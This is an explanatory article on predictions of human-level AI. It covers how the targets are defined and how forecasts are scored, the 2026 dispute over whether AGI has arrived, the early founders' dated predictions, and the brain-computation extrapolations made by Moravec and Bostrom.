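# Predicting the date of human-level AI: how the dates were reached and how they have fared

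## What exactly is being dated, and when has a prediction failed?

Predictions of human-level artificial intelligence give a year, or a probability by a year, for the arrival of machines that can do the range of intellectual work people do. Researchers have made them since the field began in the 1950s, and futurists, economists, company heads and professional forecasters now make them too. The dates run from the 1970s to well past 2100. Some were hunches, while others came from extending a curve on a chart or pooling the answers of thousands of researchers. Many of the dates have now passed, but it is difficult to judge the predictions because the people who made them had different machines in mind, and by some of their descriptions human-level AI already exists.

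### The targets

The oldest and easiest target is the Turing test. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game", in which a machine succeeds if people conversing with it in writing take it for a human being. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, says machines have probably passed and cites a result from March 2025. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, objects that much cruder programs had supposedly passed before by exploiting conversational cues and gullible judges. Because this is a criticism of the test itself, anyone who predicted only that a machine would pass it still has a fair claim to have been right.

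Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with human-level ability across most kinds of intellectual work, but more precise definitions differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, lists eight definitions of AGI and closely related concepts. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined it as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided intelligence into ten domains, adapted psychologists' tests to each, and scored GPT-4 at 27 per cent and GPT-5 at 57 per cent, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds reasoning tests for AI, requires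 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a system be able to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. A system that did most paid work but learned new skills far more slowly than a person would therefore meet OpenAI's definition but not ARC Prize's.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a term from surveys of researchers, and it has had two meanings. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who published an early survey in 2016, used it for machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The surveys by the research group AI Impacts set a much higher bar, requiring unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports one of these surveys, which questioned 2,778 published researchers in October 2023.

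Full automation of labour (FAOL), in the AI Impacts surveys, is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The definition doesn't require anyone to have put the machines to work, although Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring economic deployment too. Because an occupation consists of tasks, FAOL should follow HLMI almost immediately, but the surveyed researchers put it 69 years after HLMI.

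Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy set out the idea of transformative AI in 2016, defining it as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Modellers often take that to mean economic growth becoming ten times as fast. Because the definition rests on effects, transformative AI does not fit neatly on this ladder. Machines well short of HLMI might bring about such a change, and HLMI itself would not count as transformative if it never left the laboratory.

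The statistician I. J. Good set a higher standard in 1965 with his "ultraintelligent machine," which would far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones, which would design better ones again. Later writers gave the name "singularity" to the runaway change that might follow. The word comes from mathematics, where it can mean a point at which a quantity goes to infinity, and some published dates for the singularity are the years in which a fitted growth curve reaches infinity.

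Even when forecasters agree on what counts as human-level AI, their dates can refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is used in ordinary products and workplaces; and when it measurably affects productivity or jobs. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before their sectors showed the productivity gains. Software may spread faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months). Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 could both be right.

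### The forms a prediction takes

"Human-level AI in 2045" is a point date, and "between 2030 and 2060" is a range. "Within twenty years" sets a deadline but doesn't indicate when before it the speaker expects human-level AI to arrive. More careful forecasters attach a probability to a year. The median date is the year by which a forecaster or group gives a 50 per cent chance of arrival. The lead time is the number of years between making a prediction and the predicted date. The October 2023 survey had a median date of 2047 for HLMI, so its lead time was about 24 years.

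Turning loose remarks into dates takes judgement. For a collection of public predictions, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala assigned each statement a single "median" year. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a revised version with 65 statements, instead records the earliest year for which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not, and the latest year for which it implies that AI is less likely than not. For "AI in about 2045", both are 2045. Across the revised collection, the middle value is 2030 by Armstrong and Sotala's rule, 2037 by the earliest-year rule and 2033 by the latest-year rule.

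Both methods can misdate predictions. People who say "in about 100 years" and people who say "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, yet Armstrong and Sotala's rule could date their predictions 50 years apart. Under AI Impacts' rule, someone who remarks that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000. Someone who answers "yes" when an interviewer asks whether there will be AI in 2060 is likewise recorded as predicting 2060, even if they expect it decades sooner.

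Forecasts stated as probabilities are even harder to prove wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2047. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, that is the outcome the forecaster considered 90 per cent likely. If it arrives in 2027, something the forecaster considered unlikely but possible has happened. If it still hasn't arrived by the end of 2047, the forecaster had given that outcome a 50 per cent chance.

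No single year refutes such a forecast, but it can favour one forecaster over another. If one forecaster gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a rival gave it 90 per cent, its failure to arrive by then would favour the first by nine to one (0.9 against 0.1). The same outcome would barely separate the first forecaster from a sceptic who said 1 per cent (0.90 against 0.99), whereas an arrival would favour the first forecaster over the sceptic by ten to one. Weather forecasts can be tested together, because it should rain on about ten of every hundred days given a 10 per cent chance of rain. Human-level AI can arrive only once, so a thousand forecasts of it do not provide a thousand tests.

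A forecast date can move later without the forecaster being evasive. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. If 2027 passes without its arrival and the forecaster learns nothing else, the chance of arrival by 2047 should fall to (0.50 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10), or about 44 per cent. The median date would then be later than 2047.

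### Scoring a prediction

Four verdicts cover most cases. A prediction is *expired and false* if its date has passed and, on any fair reading, the machine it described did not exist by then. It is *expired and arguably true* if its date has passed and the systems of that time met some reasonable definition that the predictor could have accepted, but failed others. It is *still open* if its date lies ahead and nothing has settled it early. It is *too vague to judge* if it has no usable deadline ("in the foreseeable future") or a target so loose that nobody could say whether a machine had reached it. A forecast that gives a probability other than 0 or 100 per cent cannot be simply true or false, and can be scored fairly only against rival forecasts.

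When a prediction can fail also depends on whether it is for or against AI arriving by a given date. "AI by 2080" cannot fail until 2080 is over, whereas "no AI before 2080" fails as soon as AI arrives before then. AI Impacts treats "AI will not be here by 2080" as a claim that AI is less likely than not by that year, and infers nothing about when the speaker does expect it.

As long as human-level AI has not arrived, every "by" prediction whose date has passed is false, and every "not before" prediction whose date has passed is true. A tally made during that period will therefore always favour the sceptics over the optimists, even if human-level AI is only a week away.

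### Has it already arrived?

Researchers now dispute whether that period is over. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues claimed in a *Nature* comment, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist. Johnson explains in an article for the University of California that they sort the evidence into three tiers, from lowest to highest: adequate conversation; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They think the leading models meet the lower two, and they do not require the top one, which few humans meet.

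Quattrociocchi and colleagues answered that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar settings, and that high test scores do not establish it. In one comparison they cite, language models often matched people's ratings of news sources but gave confident ratings in doubtful cases where people withheld judgment. They also wrote that the models of the time lacked persistent goals and relied on humans to frame and correct their work.

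The argument intensified on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*).

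Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. He had told the podcaster Lex Fridman much the same in March, but Fortune (2026) reports that Fridman had offered him an unusual definition of AGI, as an AI that could build a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang gave no definition in his September post. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

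Astra's most striking result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that an AI must work out without instructions. ARC Prize measured its score at 62.7 per cent under standard conditions and 99.9 per cent when Astra could keep its hidden reasoning between requests. With that memory, it also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize called this meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. It had already said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

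Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the reply in *Nature*, said Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up their own list of ten things that an AGI should manage. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, mentions some of them: mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film, and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Forrester objects that several of the ten look more like superintelligence than AGI. That seems right for the screenplay, at least, since hardly any well-educated adult could write one.

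There is much less to argue about if the target is transformative AI. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add roughly a point to real interest rates, so if investors expected growth of 10 per cent, they would push those rates to around 10 per cent. Real rates have risen three or four points since 2021, which he attributes partly to spending by the big data-centre companies. They barely moved when Astra was released.

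Researchers also disagree about whether AGI already exists. Cybernews polled 103 of them between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than half thought AGI would require a technological breakthrough, while some thought it already existed. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick judged that a later Anthropic model "almost" met a deliberately limited standard, that of most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer.

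The claims have since grown. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. The blogger thezvi's *AI #196* treats the proof as genuine and reports that Anthropic has cut its computer-checkable version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof is correct, it weakens one argument of Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who attributed AI's earlier proofs largely to rapid recombination of known techniques. Two days after the announcement, Elon Musk said that superintelligence and the singularity had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

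Someone who wrote in early 2016 that AGI would arrive within ten years was right by the standard of Chen and colleagues, but clearly wrong by the AI Impacts definition of HLMI, since machines cannot yet do every task better and more cheaply than people. It is fairest to judge each prediction by the definition its author gave. If the author gave none, the natural reading is broad competence at human intellectual work, as people understood it at the time. If informed people still disagree about whether the prediction came true, the verdict is "expired and arguably true".

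The dated predictions fall into these groups, roughly in order of appearance:

| Period | Who made them | How they reached a date | Usual target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s to 1970s | Founders of AI research | Personal judgement | Human-level machines, or single feats such as winning at chess |
| 1960 onwards | Scientists and economists studying long-run growth | Fitting a curve to population or output and finding where it goes to infinity | The singularity |
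| 1970s to 2000s | Engineers and futurists | Extending the growth of computer power to the estimated power of the brain | Human-level AI |
| 1970s onwards, mostly since 2005 | Surveys of researchers | Median of many individual answers | HLMI, FAOL and similar |
| 2010s onwards | Researchers and forecasters | Judgement, or trends in test scores | Steps along the way, such as games and mathematics |
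| 2020 | Modellers of training computation | Comparing the computation needed with what developers could afford | Transformative AI |
| 2020s | Company heads, forecasting groups and sceptics | Recent trends in AI systems, or judgement | AGI soon, or no AGI for decades |

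## What dates did AI's founders give, and were they as rash as reported?

Several founders of AI research wrongly expected human-level machines within about a generation. Every deadline they set between 1950 and 1973 has passed, except for one estimate of Turing's that runs past 2050. But the popular account of their rashness contains errors. Writers have misdated one of the best-known predictions, and a journalist may have invented another. In the only known poll from the period, nearly three-quarters of the computer scientists who answered expected human-level AI to take 50 years or more. Muehlhauser (2016), writing for Open Philanthropy, traced many of the early predictions to their original texts and concluded that hype about AI did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate it.

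### Turing's two estimates

Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game and predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits of storage would play it well. After five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly. Turing also expected that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He presented both predictions as beliefs, and remarked that conjectures do no harm as long as nobody confuses them with proved facts.

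Turing was right about the hardware. The Manchester computer of 1950 stored about 165,000 binary digits, so he was counting on a six-thousandfold increase, and *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009) notes that personal computers with that much memory became common around the end of the millennium. But his prediction for 2000 was false, because programs were still short of his mark in 2009, when the record holder, Elbot, had convinced 3 of 12 interrogators (25 per cent) that it was human. If the March 2025 result that Chen and colleagues cite was the first genuine pass, he was about 25 years too early.

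In *Passed the Turing Test*, Gonçalves (2024) argues that today's language models pass in something like the way Turing intended, because they learn from experience rather than relying on prepared tricks. He also reads Turing's end-of-century forecast as part of a campaign to win over sceptics. Turing's friend Robin Gandy likewise remembered the 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* more as propaganda than as a contribution to philosophy. Both accounts are reasons not to treat "about fifty years" as a careful estimate.

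Turing gave a much longer estimate in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a 1952 BBC radio discussion. Copeland recounts in *How Did Alan Turing Propose to Test Whether a Computer Can Think?* that Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, which means not before 2052.

Retellings tend to merge the two estimates. The website Timelines reports that Turing predicted computers whose answers nobody could tell from a person's by 2000, but it omits the five-minute limit and the 70 per cent figure. Copeland calls it a myth that Turing expected machines to pass the test by the end of the century, but his essay never mentions Turing's 1950 prediction, which gave a date of about 2000 for the easier version of the test.

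### Simon and Minsky

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the first AI researchers, gave a talk in 1957 in which he said that machines could already think, learn and create. In "a visible future", he added, they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Nobody can score a visible future, but the talk also included predictions for the next ten years, which Simon published with his colleague Allen Newell in 1958:

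| Due by 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed year, because critics have no common standard for it |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | Arguably 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra |
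| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Has not happened |

Chess took forty years instead of ten, and it was the most clearly defined item on the list.

Simon's most famous prediction, made in 1960, was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Timelines lists it under 1965, the year of a later publication by Simon, and so moves its deadline from 1980 to 1985. The quotation usually appears without its context. Simon was forecasting which jobs people would hold in 1980, and he expected them to keep a comparative advantage in several, including manual work in rough surroundings, operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting customers face to face.

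Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon had anything like HLMI in mind, which seems too generous. Under comparative advantage, even if machines were better at every job, people could still find work where the machines' lead was smallest. So Simon could consistently believe that machines would be able to do everything and that people would still have jobs. His claim about what machines could do was plainly false in 1980. The context does lower the target in one respect. The AI Impacts definition of HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people at every task, and Simon never said they would be.

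Marvin Minsky, who helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name, was more cautious in 1961: "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He was 33 then and died in 2016, but the word "may" makes the statement almost impossible to refute. By 1967 he had dropped the hedge and was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and the prediction proved false.

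### I. J. Good's moving date

Good, the statistician who described the ultraintelligent machine, gave four dates in eleven years.

| Written | What Good predicted | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, if it comes within 100 years | 1979, with a range of about 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | Machines that design better machines, and an explosion in science | 1978 |
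| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not within the century | By the end of 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, plus or minus 10 years | 1984 to 2004 |

Good's 1959 estimate assumes that the machine would arrive within a century, which he thought "odds on" but not certain. If 1979 was his middle estimate on that assumption, his overall probability of arrival by that year must have been below 50 per cent. People who repeat only the "20 years" make him sound surer than he was.

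In 1962 Good gave an argument along with the date. He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, but only a million of those years were in human form, so most of the work must lie in reaching the level of a simple animal. The main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with a baby's would cost many times more, and one with the infant Newton's only slightly more than that. Engineers could educate the resulting machine and ask it to design a better one. Good put the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

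Between 1959 and 1970 he moved his central date from 1979 to 1994, which lengthened the lead time from 20 years to 24. Moving the date was reasonable, since eleven years had passed without the machine. The width of his range is harder to defend, because he had already postponed the date by fifteen years and still allowed only ten years either side, so the range ended in 2004.

### The *Life* interview

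The most extravagant date from the period appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970, in a feature by the journalist Brad Darrach on Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that within three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". A few months later it would be a genius, and soon after that its powers would be "incalculable". Darrach reported that other researchers thought this somewhat wishful and said they needed 15 years.

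Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser quotes two historians of AI, Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, who both say that Minsky objected vehemently when the article came out and wrote a rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". There are also good reasons to distrust Darrach, the reporter. Bertram Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with him, complained that Darrach described the robot Shakey hurrying from office to office, when the team had shown him nothing because they were switching computers throughout his visit. Darrach also wrote that a suitably equipped Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to Crevier it could barely manage a straight corridor. He misspelt Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

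Minsky may still have said something similar in conversation, and his own words from 1967 show that he was an optimist. But the only source for the quotation is a reporter whose subjects accused him of inventing other quotations and scenes, and Minsky disowned it, so it shouldn't count as one of his predictions. Even so, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) still cites the *Life* article as its example of someone claiming that AI is just around the corner.

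Minsky later said that he had agreed with John McCarthy, another Dartmouth organiser, who thought an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. In the earliest such remark that Muehlhauser could find from McCarthy, made in 1977, McCarthy said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that "it'll take five to 500 years". McCarthy was honest about his uncertainty, but the prediction is almost useless for scoring because its range ends in 2477. It is unclear whether either man was so cautious in 1970. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

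### What other researchers thought

Simon, Minsky and Good were people who chose to publish their expectations. A poll gives some idea of what their colleagues thought. The British AI researcher Donald Michie reported it in 1973, and it covered 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, dates the poll to 1972 and counts 63 answers to the question of when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Stuart, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, gives the breakdown:

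| Answer | People | Date implied | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 1977 | No one to score |
| 10 years | 1 | 1982 | Expired and false |
| 20 years | 16 | 1992 | Expired and false |
| 50 years | 20 | 2022 | Expired and false |
| More than 50 years | 26 | After 2022 | True |

If Chen and colleagues are right that general intelligence existed by February 2026, the twenty people who chose 50 years were only a few years out. But it is hard to argue that the machines of 2022 were at adult human level, given that even GPT-4, released the following year, fell far short on Hendrycks's measure. When Grace wrote in 2015, 46 of the 63 answers (almost three-quarters) had yet to be proved wrong. Now that 2022 has passed, that is true of only the 26 answers of "more than 50 years" (41 per cent).

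The answers are less precise than they look in the table. The poll offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so a person who expected human-level AI in 35 years had to round up or down. Muehlhauser treats the options as bands, with "50 years" covering anything from 20 to 50. On that reading, we can only say that the middle respondent expected human-level AI at some point between 1992 and 2022. The researchers also don't seem to have been asked how confident they were. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that Michie's paper says little about how the poll was done, and that it isn't clear whether he ran it himself. It also states that almost all the participants expected to wait more than twenty years, but 17 of the 63 chose twenty years or less.

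Even with these flaws, the poll is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone in early AI expected success within twenty years. The median answer was 50 years, longer than in almost all the surveys that Grace could compare it with, where 30 to 40 years was typical. The poll's 63 respondents also far outnumber the optimists whose predictions gave rise to that idea, since the collection of public predictions that AI Impacts revised contains only eleven others from before 1980. Stuart suggests that experts who volunteer predictions are more optimistic than the rest of their field, but acknowledges that the poll is a single data point.

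The 1972 poll may not reflect what researchers believed in 1960, since by then they had had sixteen years after Dartmouth to be disappointed. But there were doubters around 1960 too. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy told him that his picture of the field was "almost completely false", and Minsky offered a bet that an existing computer, the IBM 704, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce answered that these were nice bets, "but how long do we have to wait?"

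Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the Dartmouth organisers, agreed with Pierce. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would need a different type of computer, one in which large groups of components worked together and no single part had an easily described job. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported in 1960 that a study group for the US Air Force did not expect machines to do much military thinking by themselves before 1980. From this he suggested that people and computers would work in partnership for about 15 years, though he said it might be 10 or 500.

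Muehlhauser found that most early papers on AI gave no view on how fast the field would move. The doubters may have had less reason to write their views down.

### Why the optimists expected speed

The early researchers' view of chess partly explains their dates. In a 1983 book, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled the faith that whoever understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. If a few general principles lie behind all intelligent behaviour, chess is as good a place as any to find them, and a program that plays it well is a long way towards one that can do anything. On that assumption, Simon's ten years for chess is consistent with his twenty for "any work". But nearly thirty years after Deep Blue, people still argue about whether machines have general intelligence.

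The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop shows a broader version of the same confidence. It conjectures that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The organisers thought ten men could make a significant advance in two months on one or more of several problems, including using language, forming abstractions and building machines that improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues find the document surprisingly careful, and argue that it would have looked like the most reliable forecast available at the time. The organisers had built computers and written programs. They were used to getting useful results from simple models of complicated problems, and intelligence looked like another such problem.

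They also had a natural but mistaken idea of which tasks were hard. Computers were already doing mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, so it seemed reasonable that they would soon do what any child can, such as follow a sentence. Researchers later learned that seeing and moving often take a machine far more computation than formal reasoning does. Nobody had strong evidence of this in 1955, but there were grounds for caution. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the time, had 73,728 bits of memory. Anyone who expected to fit intelligence into such a machine was in effect assuming that most of what the human brain does is unnecessary for intelligence.

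### Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He argued that early success in AI research repeatedly led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties, and finally to disappointment. A 1982 *Fortune* article called the mistake behind this pattern the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that a simple system that works is the first step towards a practical, intelligent machine.

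The next step so often failed partly because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the problem. Suppose a program tries every sequence of actions, with ten choices at each step. A computer of the 1960s could check the 1,000 sequences in a three-step problem, but not the 10<sup>20</sup> in a twenty-step one. Success on the small problem is therefore little evidence of how far away the large one is. Dreyfus also pointed to how people understand ambiguous sentences and recognise objects. They rely on context for the first and do the second without consciously following rules, so he doubted that programmers could reproduce either ability by writing rules down.

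AI researchers hardly answered Dreyfus. Muehlhauser expected his 1965 report to be poor, but after reading it he says that the researchers who did reply often misrepresented it, in ways anyone could detect by checking the original. Dreyfus hurt his own case by comparing the field to alchemy. He was also an outsider with no background in computing, and some histories, including McCorduck's, gave Muehlhauser the impression that Dreyfus was badly informed and that researchers were right to ignore him. Muehlhauser himself thinks Dreyfus was largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons.

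Armstrong and colleagues mostly agree. They credit Dreyfus with foreseeing that the optimism of 1965 would fade, that good chess programs were still a long way off, and that ambiguity in language would be a serious obstacle. But they think he went too far when he wrote that computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and that no one could yet work directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought researchers would eventually have to consider non-digital machines.

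Whether that conclusion still looks right depends on what Dreyfus meant by a digital computer. Muehlhauser thinks the rest of the report makes clear that he meant one programmed with the hand-written symbolic rules of his day. Armstrong and colleagues read him as setting a limit on digital machines in general, and give no weight to his later insistence that he had never called AI impossible. On the narrower reading he still looks right in 2026, since the leading systems learn to use language from enormous amounts of data rather than from hand-written rules. He was wrong on the broader reading, because those systems run on digital chips. Either way, his critique was a good reason to reject Simon's date of 1980 but offered no better one, since he never said how long the obstacles would last.

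### The retreat from dates after 1973

By the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had realised that human-level AI would be much harder than the founders had expected. There had been setbacks since at least 1966, when a US advisory committee found no immediate prospect of machine translation for general scientific text and the government cancelled its funding. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks had severe limits, and research on them soon lost almost all its funding. The British government ended support for AI at all but two universities on the basis of a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill. DARPA, the US military research agency, cut its AI funding at about the same time.

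Historians disagree about how bad the 1970s were for AI. Nils Nilsson, himself an early AI researcher, called the decade from about 1975 a boom, because the promise of useful applications kept total funding up. But the money increasingly went to a different goal. Nilsson wrote that during the 1970s researchers turned from general problem solvers to expert programs, partly because general intelligence had proved very hard to build.

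Each of these "expert systems" used the knowledge of human specialists to do one narrow job. The first commercial success, R1, configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Spending on AI grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own.

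Hardly anyone gave a date for human-level AI during this boom, because companies wanted programs for specific tasks, such as configuring computers. Older researchers also warned against repeating the exaggeration of the 1960s. Patrick Winston of MIT complained in 1982 that the field was being "whipsawed by our history" and said that researchers had been locked into ever greater exaggeration when money was scarce. In 1984, Minsky and Roger Schank said that expert systems were mostly twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical, and that real advances would require breakthroughs in programming. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a panel that year, at which senior researchers urged their colleagues not to raise expectations they could not meet.

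Muehlhauser knew of no survey on the timing of human-level AI between Michie's and one in 2005. In the collection that AI Impacts revised, only three individual predictions were made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. Both men estimated the computing power of the human brain and projected the growth of computer power until it reached that level, rather than basing their dates on expert systems.

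## How were dates drawn from the growth of computer power?

Moravec and Waltz replaced the founders' intuition with a sum that anyone could check. It begins with an estimate of how many operations per second the human brain performs. This is the anchor, the level that computers have to reach. Dividing it by the speed of a present-day computer gives the size of the gap, and so the number of times computers must double in power. Multiplying the number of doublings by the time each one takes gives the wait:

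date = starting year + doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(anchor ÷ present level)

Here log<sub>2</sub> of a number means how many doublings it takes to reach that number from 1, so log<sub>2</sub> of 8 is 3.

The doubling time usually came from Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, noted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years from then on. Forecasters extended the law to the amount of computing a given sum of money buys. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used doubling times of both 12 and 18 months, and doubted that the law could support predictions more than about 15 years ahead.

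He put the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 at 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second and the brain at 10<sup>14</sup>, his lower estimate. On those figures the brain was about 67 times faster, a gap of just over six doublings. At 12 months per doubling, supercomputers would close the gap in 2004, and at 18 months, in 2007.

A large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power changes the predicted date fairly little. If computer power doubles every 18 months, an estimate ten times too low leaves out 3.3 doublings and makes the date five years too early. Two forecasters whose estimates differ by a factor of a thousand will get dates only 15 years apart. The choice of computer can matter more. A $20 million supercomputer costs 20,000 times as much as a $1,000 home computer, so a forecaster who bases the date on the home computer adds about 21 years.

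The table applies the formula to the fastest supercomputer of late 1997 and to a 1999 laptop. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec put the $1,600 laptop at a little over 500 million instructions per second.

| Computer | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Date if power doubles every 12 months | Date if power doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer | 10<sup>14</sup> | 2004 | 2007 |
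| Supercomputer | 10<sup>17</sup> | 2014 | 2022 |
| Laptop | 10<sup>14</sup> | 2017 | 2025 |
| Laptop | 10<sup>17</sup> | 2027 | 2040 |

With a doubling every two years, the last date becomes 2054. Anyone who did this sum in the late 1990s for an affordable machine was therefore likely to get a date between the 2010s and the middle of the century.

### Estimating the brain

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) bases its estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because biologists understand the retina well and robot-vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole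 brain takes about 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second.

The last step is the risky one because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina. Bostrom thought that any error would make the estimate too high. He reasoned that evolution has probably made edge detection more efficient than higher thought, so the cortex should contain at least as much redundancy as the retina.

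Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> instructions per second, one-thirtieth of that estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody has measured that fraction. If the estimate had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the check is very weak.

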